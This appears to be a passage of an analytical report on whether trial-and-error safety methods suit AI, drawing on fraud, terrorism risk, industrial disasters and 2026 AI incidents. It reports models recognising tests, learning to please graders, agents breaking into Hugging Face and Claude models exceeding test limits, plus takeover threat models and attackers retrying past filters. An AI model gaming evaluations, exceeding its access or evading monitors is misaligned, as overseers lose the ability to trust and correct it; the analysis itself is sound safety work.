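Like OxyContin users, fraudsters have a motive that persists and substitutes to turn to. If one company's chatbot refuses to write a scam message, they can use another company's chatbot, download a model or write the message themselves. Nearly all may switch, so the benefit of refusals depends on *r*, which here means how much worse the next-best tool is. If that tool produces scams that are 70% as successful, and everyone switches to it, refusals cut the harm by 30%. That benefit shrinks as freely available models improve.

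Measures nearer the victim don't depend on which tool the fraudster used. A bank that delays a large first payment to a new account gives the customer time to reconsider, whether a chatbot or a person wrote the message. This is closer to removing carbon monoxide from the gas supply. For hacking, the equivalent is to repair software flaws before attackers find them. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders first to try to do this. Attackers can still target organisations that haven't installed the repairs, so protecting a few large companies could shift attacks to hospitals and small firms.

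Attackers also try again after a failure. Suppose a filter stops 99% of harmful requests. That would be excellent protection for ordinary users who each come across a hazard once. But an attacker who makes 200 different attempts has an 87% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰), if the attempts are independent. The attacker can then reuse the one that worked and share it with others. A filter's success rate on a fixed set of test prompts is therefore a poor guide to how it will do against people who adapt to it.

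A safeguard's effect is also harder to measure when the hazard responds to it. A company can see fewer fraud attempts on its chatbot because fraudsters have given up or because they have moved elsewhere. To tell the difference, officials would need to track losses from all fraud, including fraud that involves no AI. That would show whether people are losing less money overall, even if nobody can say which tools the fraudsters used.

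### Opponents who choose their targets

Terrorism analysts have argued for years about how to calculate risk when an opponent reacts. A common formula, which the US Department of Homeland Security has used, is:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the damage if it does. But protecting one target changes the threat to every other target.

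Imagine two railway stations. A successful attack would kill 100 people at the first and 80 at the second, and without guards an attack on either has a 50% chance of success. Past attacks suggest that 90% of attackers choose the first station, so the expected number of deaths per attack is 49 (0.9 × 0.5 × 100 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 80). Guards at the first station then cut the chance of success there to 10%.

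If attackers keep choosing stations as before, expected deaths per attack fall from 49 to 13, a 73% reduction. But attackers who see the guards will go to the second station, where the expected number is 40, so the actual reduction is 18%. The guards still help, but an analyst who assumed fixed probabilities would overestimate how much.

Louis Anthony Cox criticised the formula on these grounds in 2008, and a committee of the US National Research Council made a similar objection that year to the government's assessment of bioterrorism risks. Cox argued that threat depends partly on the defender's decisions, so multiplying fixed numbers can direct money to the wrong places. An attacker might read a published risk assessment to learn which targets the defender considers safe. Cox and other critics prefer models in which the defender chooses first and the attacker then picks the best remaining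 option.

In 2010, Barry Ezell and colleagues defended using probabilities to express the defender's uncertainty about what attackers will do. Analysts can revise these probabilities for each set of defences they consider. Models of perfectly strategic attackers are also flawed, because real attackers may be badly informed or attached to a symbolic target. Both sides would accept a calculation of how the attacker's choices change after each safeguard, which cannot be made from past frequencies alone.

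The same applies to AI misuse. If 90% of recorded attacks used one technique, blocking that technique will not necessarily prevent 90% of future attacks. A planner can use Haddon's list of strategies to consider how an attacker would respond to each measure.

### AI systems that recognise tests

The incremental method assumes that a hazard behaves much the same whether or not anyone is measuring it. A steering column bends the same way in a laboratory as on the road, but software can behave differently when it is being tested. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. University researchers had noticed the difference by measuring emissions while driving.

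Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model may learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it, because tests often contain clues such as invented company names or suspiciously easy chances to misbehave. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that recent models often recognise when they may be in a test. This makes good test results weaker evidence, although it doesn't prove that a model would behave worse outside tests.

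Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the tasks it treats as real and in none it treats as tests. It recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 10% of real tasks for tests. Its developers would measure a failure rate of 0.5%, while the rate in real use would be 4.5%.

Now suppose the developers retrain the model and the only effect is that it recognises 99% of tests. The measured failure rate falls to 0.05%, which looks like a tenfold improvement, but the rate in real use is still 4.5%. Repeating the cycle would make matters worse, because the developers would keep whichever changes made the model better at recognising tests.

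Training can create a related problem even when a model does not distinguish tests from real use. In reinforcement learning, a grader, which may be a person, a program or another AI model, scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the scores don't reflect everything that matters, the model can learn to score well instead of doing the task well. A coding model might write a program that passes the grader's checks but fails in ordinary use. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a July 2026 paper by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, found that reinforcement learning can teach models to pursue what their grader rewards even when this conflicts with what users or developers want.

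Unlike risk compensation, this makes the measurement itself unreliable. When drivers respond to better brakes by following other cars too closely, police records still include the extra crashes. When a model learns what its graders look for, fewer of its failures may be recorded even though they continue. AI agents went further when they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored.

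Developers can reduce the problem by collecting evidence that is harder for a model to anticipate. They can build tests from real tasks, keep some checks out of training and review a random sample of real conversations. They can also look for internal signs that a model has recognised a test, and check whether suppressing those signs changes its behaviour. Comparing failure rates in tests and in real use is especially valuable, as it was in the Volkswagen case. But it works only if someone can identify failures in real use, which is easier when a program crashes than when advice is subtly biased.

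### How fast must the response be?

Incremental methods can work against hazards that adapt, and medicine and computer security have used them this way for decades. Influenza viruses change constantly, so the World Health Organization recommends new vaccine strains twice a year. Doctors switch antibiotics as bacteria become resistant. Software companies release security patches every month, or sooner in an emergency. Nobody in these fields expects a permanent solution, but each new measure prevents harm until the hazard adapts again.

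This works only if defenders respond quickly compared with the hazard. Suppose a new safeguard cuts harm by a fraction *e*, attackers take time *A* to get round it, and defenders then take time *R* to notice and introduce a new one. If the old safeguard is useless in the meantime, then:

average reduction in harm = *e* × *A* ÷ (*A* + *R*)

For a safeguard that cuts harm by 90% and lasts 30 days, the results are as follows.

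| Time to respond | Average reduction in harm |
|---|---|
| 3 days | 82% |
| 10 days | 68% |
| 30 days | 45% |
| 1 year | 7% |

To keep three-quarters of the benefit, defenders must respond in no more than a third of the time that attackers need. If attackers adapt in a month, defenders have ten days to notice the problem, fix it and deliver the fix. Road safety officials often took years, which was acceptable because the physics of a crash does not change in response to safeguards. Developers that run their own models can deliver a change within days or hours, so delivery need not be the slow step.

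Measurement may take longer. By the rule of thumb for detecting an effect, researchers need about 24 cases without a safeguard to recognise that it halves the harm. If they have five days to count, they need about five cases a day. Scam messages are common enough for this, but major cyberattacks are too rare, so defenders against them have to rely on tests, investigations of single cases and safeguards that remain useful when attackers change their methods.

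Even established systems sometimes fall behind a changing hazard. Manufacturers need about six months to make influenza vaccine, so experts must choose the strains well before winter. In the 2014–15 season, the main virus changed after they had chosen, and the vaccine reduced illness in the United States by only about 19%. Responding faster can also spread a fault to every user at once, as CrowdStrike's security update did.

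Influenza laboratories can detect changes in the virus because sampling it does not alter its behaviour. In the formula, *R* includes the time it takes to notice that a safeguard has stopped working. If an AI model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and nobody can identify its failures in real use, that time has no upper limit, even if the developer could deliver a repair quickly.

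## Does reducing small harms reduce the risk of a disaster?

The incremental method depends on learning from frequent harms, and rare catastrophes provide few cases to learn from. It could still help if small and large accidents have the same causes, because safeguards against the small ones would also make the large ones less likely. Industrial safety managers have relied on this idea since the 1930s.

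### Heinrich's triangle

Herbert Heinrich worked for an insurance company and studied about 50,000 industrial accidents. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* recounts that his 1931 book, *Industrial Accident Prevention*, gave a ratio of 300 accidents with no injury to 29 with minor injuries and one with a major injury. People usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many companies concluded that reducing the less serious accidents at the base would also reduce major injuries.

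This conclusion doesn't follow from the ratio alone. Suppose a refinery has 100 minor injuries a year, 98 from slips and hand tools and two from leaks of flammable gas, and only the leaks can cause an explosion. If better boots and tools halve the injuries from slips and hand tools, total injuries fall by 49%, but an explosion is just as likely as before. Heinrich was writing about similar accidents, such as repeated slips on the same floor, but companies often applied his ratio to accidents of every kind.

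Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio, because his original data are not available. *Is the Principle of a Stable Heinrich Ratio a Myth?* looked for a fixed ratio in emergency department visits, medication errors and British road accidents. The ratios varied widely, and the study concluded that reducing minor incidents will not necessarily reduce major ones proportionally.

There is better support for a weaker claim, that places with many injuries are more likely to have a death later. In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) used data on 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012 to test whether injuries at a mine in one year predicted a death there in the next. Each additional permanently disabling injury multiplied the odds of a death by 6.6, and each additional injury that kept a worker from normal work for some days raised them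 by 10%.

Much of this came from the size of the mines. A mine with 1,000 workers has more sprained wrists than a mine with ten, and more deaths, even if both are equally safe. After Yorio and Moore allowed for hours worked and for the other kinds of incident, a disabling injury raised the odds of a death by only 37%, and less serious injuries no longer predicted deaths. Incidents that hurt nobody still predicted deaths, but each raised the odds by only 2%. Mines have to report such incidents when they are potentially serious, such as gas explosions, long fires and roof falls. But the margins of error overlap, so the study does not show that these incidents predict deaths better than ordinary injuries do.

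The study also provides little evidence about disasters, because it counted a year with one death the same as a year with many, and nearly all of the 668 fatal years in its data had a single death.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigated and described what happened in its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007).

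Workers restarting part of the refinery after maintenance pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. Shortly before the explosion the liquid stood at 158 feet, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. Relief valves then opened, and liquid shot out of a vent stack, a 1950s design with no flare to burn off escaping gas safely. The liquid formed a cloud of vapour, which probably caught fire when an idling pickup truck backfired. All the dead were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the base of the stack.

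The refinery had a very low rate of personal injuries. According to Safety News Alert's *Investigators say BP was sweating the small stuff*, contractors had just returned from a lunch celebrating their excellent record. The standard American injury rate excludes deaths, so it left out the 23 people who had died at the refinery over the previous 30 years.

The CSB concluded that the low injury rate had misled BP about process safety (the control of fires, explosions and chemical releases). BP's executives measured and rewarded personal safety instead. British regulators had already warned, after accidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland, that injury figures do not reliably measure the risk of a major accident.

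Better warnings were available. The same stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents, and the liquid in the tower had risen too high during most earlier restarts. Neither BP nor the previous owner, Amoco, investigated these events. The federal workplace safety agency was also likely to miss such warnings, because it concentrated its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates. The CSB recommended tracking near misses and signs of neglect that appear before anything goes wrong, such as overdue equipment inspections.

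### Deepwater Horizon

Five years later, BP was drilling the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico from the Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned by Transocean. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up the well and exploded, killing 11 people and injuring 17 (CSB, *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well*, 2016). The rig had gone seven years without an injury serious enough to keep a worker off the job. On the day of the explosion, officials from both companies had praised the crew's injury record.

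In its preliminary findings, the CSB concluded that regulators had judged offshore safety largely by deaths and personal injuries from causes such as falls and dropped objects, and that these figures had drawn attention away from measures of the risk of a catastrophe. It also concluded that the companies had not learned enough from Texas City.

Transocean had had two close calls in the previous four months:

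- In December 2009, oil and gas flowed up a well onto another of its rigs, in the North Sea. Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012) quotes the inquiry's view that this "eerily foretold" the later disaster. Transocean wrote an advisory about it but did not share it with the Deepwater Horizon's crew.
- On 8 March 2010, oil or gas pushed into the well that the Deepwater Horizon itself was drilling. The crew did not notice for 33 minutes, according to Safety+Health's *Missing the 'bigger picture'*. BP investigated, but the CSB found that it looked only at the geology, to reduce lost drilling time. Transocean apparently changed nothing.

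Transocean later told its shareholders that, by its own measures, 2010 had been the best year for safety in its history.

Two explosions at sites with good injury records show that a site can have few injuries and still be at risk of an explosion. Handrails and gloves prevent everyday injuries, while working alarms and well-maintained valves prevent explosions, so a manager can neglect the alarms for years without affecting the injury rate. The two cases do not prove that injury records are worthless, because many sites with equally good records never exploded, and nobody held an inquiry into them.

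### Two hazards with the same expected toll

Suppose a country has 1,000 ordinary hazards that each kill 10 people a year, and one catastrophic hazard with a 0.1% chance each year of killing 10 million. The ordinary hazards together have the same expected toll as the catastrophic one, 10,000 deaths a year (1,000 × 10 and 0.001 × 10,000,000). But only the ordinary hazards cause deaths often enough to produce a useful record.

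| | 1,000 ordinary hazards | One catastrophic hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Deaths in a typical decade | About 100,000 | None |
| Chance of a decade without deaths | Practically zero | 99.0% |
| The same chance after a safeguard halves the risk | Practically zero | 99.5% |
| Data needed beforehand to recognise the halving | Less than a day | About 24,000 years |

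The last row uses the earlier rule of thumb that it takes about 24 cases to recognise a halving. If deaths are independent, the ordinary hazards produce 24 cases in less than a day. For the catastrophic hazard, 24 cases means 24 separate disasters, which would take about 24,000 years at an average of one every thousand years.

If a disaster is rare, a decade without one is almost equally likely whether or not the safeguard works. Someone who starts out 50% confident that the safeguard has halved the risk should be only 50.1% confident after ten years without a disaster. By the rule of three, it would take about 3,000 years without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that the yearly risk was below 0.1%.

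Officials who rely on recorded deaths can also make bad decisions. If they halve all the ordinary hazards, recorded deaths fall by 50%, but the total expected toll falls by only 25%, from 20,000 to 15,000. If they funded this by cutting maintenance, and the cuts doubled the chance of the catastrophe, recorded deaths would still fall by half in nearly every year, but the expected toll would rise to 25,000. Similarly, BP sought budget cuts of 25% at Texas City in 1999 and again in 2005, even though much of the equipment was in disrepair, and the injury rate did not reveal the danger.

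### How aviation and nuclear power use near misses

Disasters often have harmless predecessors. Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, the same type of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at low power, and someone noticed the open valve in time. The operators at Three Mile Island never received an effective warning.

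Airlines had a similar experience in 1974, when a TWA jet hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew descended too early, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had nearly crashed there after making the same mistake, but United had told only its own pilots. Partly in response, the US government set up a confidential reporting system in 1976, run by NASA, so that airlines could learn from each other's close calls.

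Near misses vary widely in how close they come to disaster, so collecting them isn't enough. Some airlines also rate each event by the most plausible accident it could have led to and how good the remaining safeguards were.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further and calculates a probability. Its analysts take whatever failed as given, then estimate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. Imagine an industry in which a dangerous fault occurs ten times a year and has to get past two safeguards, each of which fails 1% of the time. If the safeguards are independent, the expected number of disasters is:

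10 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.001 per year

That is the same 0.1% as for the catastrophic hazard above. A fault that gets past the first safeguard scores 1 in 100, because only the second was left to prevent a disaster. A fault that the first safeguard stops scores 1 in 10,000. If engineers count faults instead of disasters, they need about 2.4 years of earlier data, instead of 24,000, to recognise the effect of a measure that halves the number of faults.

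The commission also scores periods when a safeguard was missing or damaged, even if the safeguard was not needed during that time. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The lining held, but the commission put the chance of serious damage to the reactor core at about 6 in 1,000.

These calculations depend on knowing how often each safeguard fails. If both safeguards in the example share a weakness, the true risk could be many times higher than 0.1%. The calculations also leave out any route to disaster that nobody has imagined. Near-miss counts, like incident counts, rise when people report more.

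### What would count as a near miss for AI?

A near miss for AI would be an event that could have led to a catastrophe if one or two more things had gone wrong. Most everyday AI errors do not qualify. A chatbot getting a date wrong has little in common with an AI agent breaking into a computer, so halving the number of wrong dates would tell us little about the risk of a disaster. A coding model cheating on its tests is a more relevant warning, because the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were also trying to beat a scoring system.

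To judge how close an incident came to disaster, analysts need to know the steps that lead to it. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps these steps for six kinds of risk. For chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant abilities, the event is the release of a weapon, and the consequence is mass injury and death. A refused request for instructions is therefore an early near miss, while the arrest of someone who has already made a pathogen is a very late one. Chin's maps show the order of the steps but not their probabilities.

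A failed safeguard can indicate a risk of disaster even if no one is known to have exploited it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that one of the company's automated filters had a gap that the company didn't notice for eleven months. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the gap led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. The nuclear commission would treat such a gap much as it treated the hole in the reactor lid, by asking how many dangerous requests probably arrived during those months and what other safeguards could have stopped them.

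### Have the 2026 incidents been analysed this way?

Developers have begun to look for near misses and investigate them in detail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

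Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some tests with internet access, which included a fourth case. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four cases, but no others as serious.

The result is encouraging, but four cases are a small test of a search method. A scan that catches only 47% of such cases would still find all four about 5% of the time. The scan's designers also knew in advance what those four looked like. Dividing four by 481 million would not give a useful incident rate, because the first stage of the scan flagged only about 2% of the transcripts for possible signs of internet access. In the rest, the model probably had no way to reach an outside system.

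A separate test shows how much the choice of exposure matters. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the model went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs (21%, with an uncertainty range of about 11% to 35%), and that its actions affected real people and organisations.

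At that rate, about 115 runs would produce the 24 cases that researchers need to detect a halving. Developers can repeat the test whenever they like, so they can measure some near misses far faster than a nuclear regulator can. But the rate could also fall because the model has learned to recognise the test.

People also disagree about what these events mean. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and did not show misaligned goals. The company later retreated from this position, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that it could have handled the matter better.

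The configuration error explains how Claude reached real systems, and a model that believes it is in a simulation may not intend any harm. But the error only removed a barrier. An analyst would also want to know why the model carried on, whether it noticed signs that the systems were real, and what would have stopped it from doing something worse. The Texas City inquiry quoted a warning from the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia that investigators who stop at the broken part and the person nearest to it can leave everyone believing the problem is solved.

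Anthropic's two assessments focus on what the incidents show about the models' alignment. METR reconstructed what the AI agents did in the Hugging Face attack and why. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the probability that any of these events would have become a catastrophe. Nuclear analysts can draw on decades of records of how often pumps and valves fail, but there are no comparable figures for how often a monitor misses an AI agent that is trying to avoid it. Any such figures would also change with each new model.

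Even a rough rating would help, such as one based on the airlines' two questions. An AI agent that broke into a system and could have copied itself elsewhere would rate much higher than one that read a single file and stopped. These ratings would show which incidents deserve the most attention, but not the size of the total risk.

### METR's review and the meaning of a clean record

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale of the example above. In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from "very low" in its previous report. It argues, among other things, that experience with its earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the newer ones. This argument relies partly on a clean record, and Anthropic acknowledges that as models grow, their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly.

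Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess in October was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

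The review was fairly light. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact it. The company made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during its checks.

It matters why the risk of a disaster is low, because safeguards and limited capability can each produce a record with no disasters. Suppose two companies have AI agents that each make 100 dangerous attempts a year. An attempt becomes a disaster only if the model can complete it and the safeguards fail to stop it.

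| | Chance the model can carry an attempt through | Chance the safeguards miss it | Expected disasters per year | Expected disasters per year if the first chance rises to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A: weak model, useless safeguards | 0.001% | 100% | 0.001 | 10 |
| Company B: stronger model, good safeguards | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.01 |

Today each company has a 99% chance of going a decade without a disaster, so nobody could tell them apart by their records. Once their models improve, Company A can expect a disaster about every five weeks and Company B one every hundred years. Company B's risk may be higher than that, because a more capable model may also be better at getting past safeguards.

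Limited capability still protects against harm, and it fits Haddon's strategy of reducing the amount of the hazard. But this protection lasts only until a more capable model arrives, so a developer that depends on it has to repeat the assessment for each new model and cannot rely on the previous model's good record.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also cited limited capabilities among its reasons for thinking the risk was low, and models have improved a great deal since. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more private data than the October review. In November, it agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that can automate AI research.

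## Can society learn by trial and error if one failure may be irreversible?

The incremental method, including the study of near misses, depends on a society surviving its failures and being able to apply what it learns. A society could not do this after an irreversible failure. People disagree about whether AI could cause such a failure and, if it could, how far to rely on trial and error.

### The case for learning as we go

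Jason Crawford, who wrote the essay on how steel mills became safer, argued in *Towards a Philosophy of Safety* (2022) that safety is part of progress. People in industrial societies are far less likely than their ancestors to die of famine, infection or fire, largely because of better technology. New machines brought new dangers, but engineers and legislators reduced many of these too. On this view, halting a technology while it is still dangerous also halts the work that would make it safe. Crawford thinks safety takes deliberate effort, and he wants people to anticipate hazards more than they did in the past.

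The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a fuller case for learning by trial and error with AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by Columbia University's Knight Institute in 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI's effects to be large but to take decades, because organisations have to change before they can make much use of a new technology. Electric motors did little for factory productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned their factories around production lines. Change is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Driverless cars took over two decades to develop because each round of driving on real roads had to be safe before the next could be larger.

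If AI spreads this slowly, the incremental method has time to work. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, but its owner would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They treat deception by AI systems as an engineering problem that developers can work on by examining a model's internal workings and using other AI systems to help detect it.

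"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then ruled out an impact. The paper also argues against basing policy on estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events or precise models from which to calculate that probability.

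### How their forecasts have done

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of slow economic change has held up so far. Their May 2026 piece for the Knight Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, cites the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that American economic growth had been about average and unemployment was below 5%. A critical essay, *AI is not normal technology*, also says they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market up to 2035.

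They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. The prediction still holds, but only barely. On the forecasting site Metaculus, ten professionals beat a team of the best AI forecasters by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores in that comparison date from 2024. The Metaculus comparison doesn't rely on old human scores, and it also shows AI nearly level with people.

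Narayanan and Kapoor's broader prediction, that AI would far surpass people at relatively few real-world thinking tasks, looks weaker because mathematics is turning into a large exception. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, describes the disarray this caused among mathematicians.

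They also wrote that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, without waiting for a hospital to buy and test a system.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expected that AI systems trained to maximise a single score over a long period would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. The attack on Hugging Face counts against this, because AI agents trying to learn how a test was scored broke into a company that had given them no access. But the damage was limited and OpenAI changed its practices afterwards, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to learn.

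The prediction that AI will not be much better than people at persuading others to act against their own interests has not been settled. Testing it properly would mean trying to get people to harm themselves.

Narayanan (2026) has since said, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, that his and Kapoor's argument holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems in a repeating cycle. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced research to look for early signs of this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. In their first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers written by AI agents.

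### Resilience as the main policy

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, the ability to absorb harm, limit its spread and recover. In their May 2026 essay, they contrast this with "extraordinary" intervention, which has up to three features: it acts on anticipated harm, it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. They accept that such measures may sometimes be right, but argue that a measure needs stronger justification the more of these features it has.

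They doubt that restricting access to AI would work for long. Controls on nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium being hard to make. AI has no such bottleneck, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. A government that relied on restrictions would have to keep tightening them, and a cheaper training method could still make them ineffective and leave society unprepared.

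Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws faster than a person can, and defenders have used them to repair their own systems. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

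Restriction and resilience can also support each other, because a short restriction helps much more when defenders are ready to use the time. Suppose a developer keeps a powerful hacking tool from attackers for four months. If defenders repair 10% of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, 66% are still vulnerable when the attackers get the tool (0.9⁴). If they repair 30% a month, only 24% are.

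The essay concedes that governments have done little to build resilience. A president may be able to restrict a few companies with one order, but resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation from thousands of hospitals, schools and power companies. Home safety programmes failed in the 1950s for a similar reason. Nobody had both the job of preventing injuries and the power to change stoves and stairs.

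### The case that one failure could be final

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers will get only one real attempt at controlling an AI system far more capable than people. Developers can experiment repeatedly on weaker systems, but those systems could not take over even if they tried. The same methods must then work the first time on a system that could, because nobody will be able to correct a failure.

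Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to space probes, which engineers test thoroughly on the ground but cannot retrieve after launch. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software reported thrust in imperial units and another expected metric. NASA could learn from the loss and send other probes, but Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity would not get a second try after such a failure with AI.

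The possibility of an AI takeover is a problem for any safety case built on test results. By the rule of three, 1,000 tests without a failure suggest a failure rate below 0.3%. But that estimate applies only to similar systems in similar circumstances, and a system that has the chance to take over is in new circumstances.

John Wentworth, who researches AI alignment, argued in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that if trial and error is enough to make AI safe, people will probably succeed anyway, so researchers should work on the cases where it isn't enough. A sudden takeover is one such case, but there are slower ones. Training can reward a system for hiding problems from the people who judge it. People may also not know what to check. In one of his examples, an AI system designs a cheap fusion generator that works perfectly, and nobody thinks to ask whether it could easily be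 turned into a bomb.

Wentworth's argument is about where to direct research, and it doesn't show that trial and error will fail. Wentworth may also be too confident about the easier cases, because people don't always correct a fault that experience has revealed. BP, for example, did not fix the vent stack at Texas City even after eight serious releases.

Nassim Taleb and four co-authors gave the general argument about ruin in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014). Ruin is a loss from which there is no recovery, and a high average return can hide the risk of it. For example, a bet that doubles your money 90% of the time and takes all of it the other 10% multiplies your money by 1.8 on average. If you stake everything in each of 20 rounds, the average result is about 127,000 times your starting money, but there is an 88% chance that you end up with nothing.

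Even a small risk of ruin eventually makes ruin almost certain if it is repeated without getting smaller. A constant 1% annual risk, for example, becomes a 63% risk over a century. But if safety work halved the risk every year, the total would never exceed 2%, because 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% and so on adds up to 2%. An incremental method could therefore still be reasonable, provided the first risks are small and people can learn how to reduce them from something other than the disaster itself.

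Taleb and his co-authors limited strict precaution to harms that could spread everywhere and never be undone. They applied it to genetically modified crops, which many scientists thought a poor example, and generally left out nuclear power because its accidents are more local. AI software can be copied around the world, so it meets the condition about spread better than a nuclear reactor does. But avoiding AI could also risk ruin, for example if AI would have helped stop a deadly pandemic, and the argument includes no method for choosing between two such risks.

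In its reply, the AI Futures Project challenges the idea of a speculative risk. It gives the example of early March 2020, when some people saw how fast COVID-19 was spreading and expected a pandemic. Others thought this prediction relied on too many unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread as easily outside China as within it. Those who waited for proof prepared too late. The group admits that other scares came to nothing, but argues that uncertainty about a danger doesn't justify acting as if it were absent.

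Narayanan and Kapoor recommend early warning systems and research into AI risks, even though they consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, so this argument is partly a reply to something they did not say. The larger disagreement is about timing. The AI Futures Project expected recursive self-improvement within two to ten years of its reply. It also points out that AI companies can use their own new models at once, so slow adoption by hospitals or factories would not slow this process.

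### The premises, one by one

The argument for an irreversible failure needs four claims to be true, and people dispute all of them.

1. Developers will build AI systems powerful enough to do irreversible damage. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this unless governments stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities may keep rising, but they think people can limit how much power a capable system gets.
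2. At least one such system will act in a way that causes the damage, either on its own or because someone directs it to. Models that recognise tests or pursue what their grader rewards are evidence that training can produce unintended behaviour. They are much weaker evidence that a future system would try to take over.
3. Experience with weaker systems will not prevent it. Clean test results may not carry over to stronger systems, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue. But the 2026 hacking incidents revealed some dangerous behaviour while the harm was still small, and developers can learn from that.
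4. Once the damage begins, other defences will not contain it. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on many layers of ordinary security. The AI Futures Project compares this to using a good password against a national intelligence agency, which has too many other ways in.

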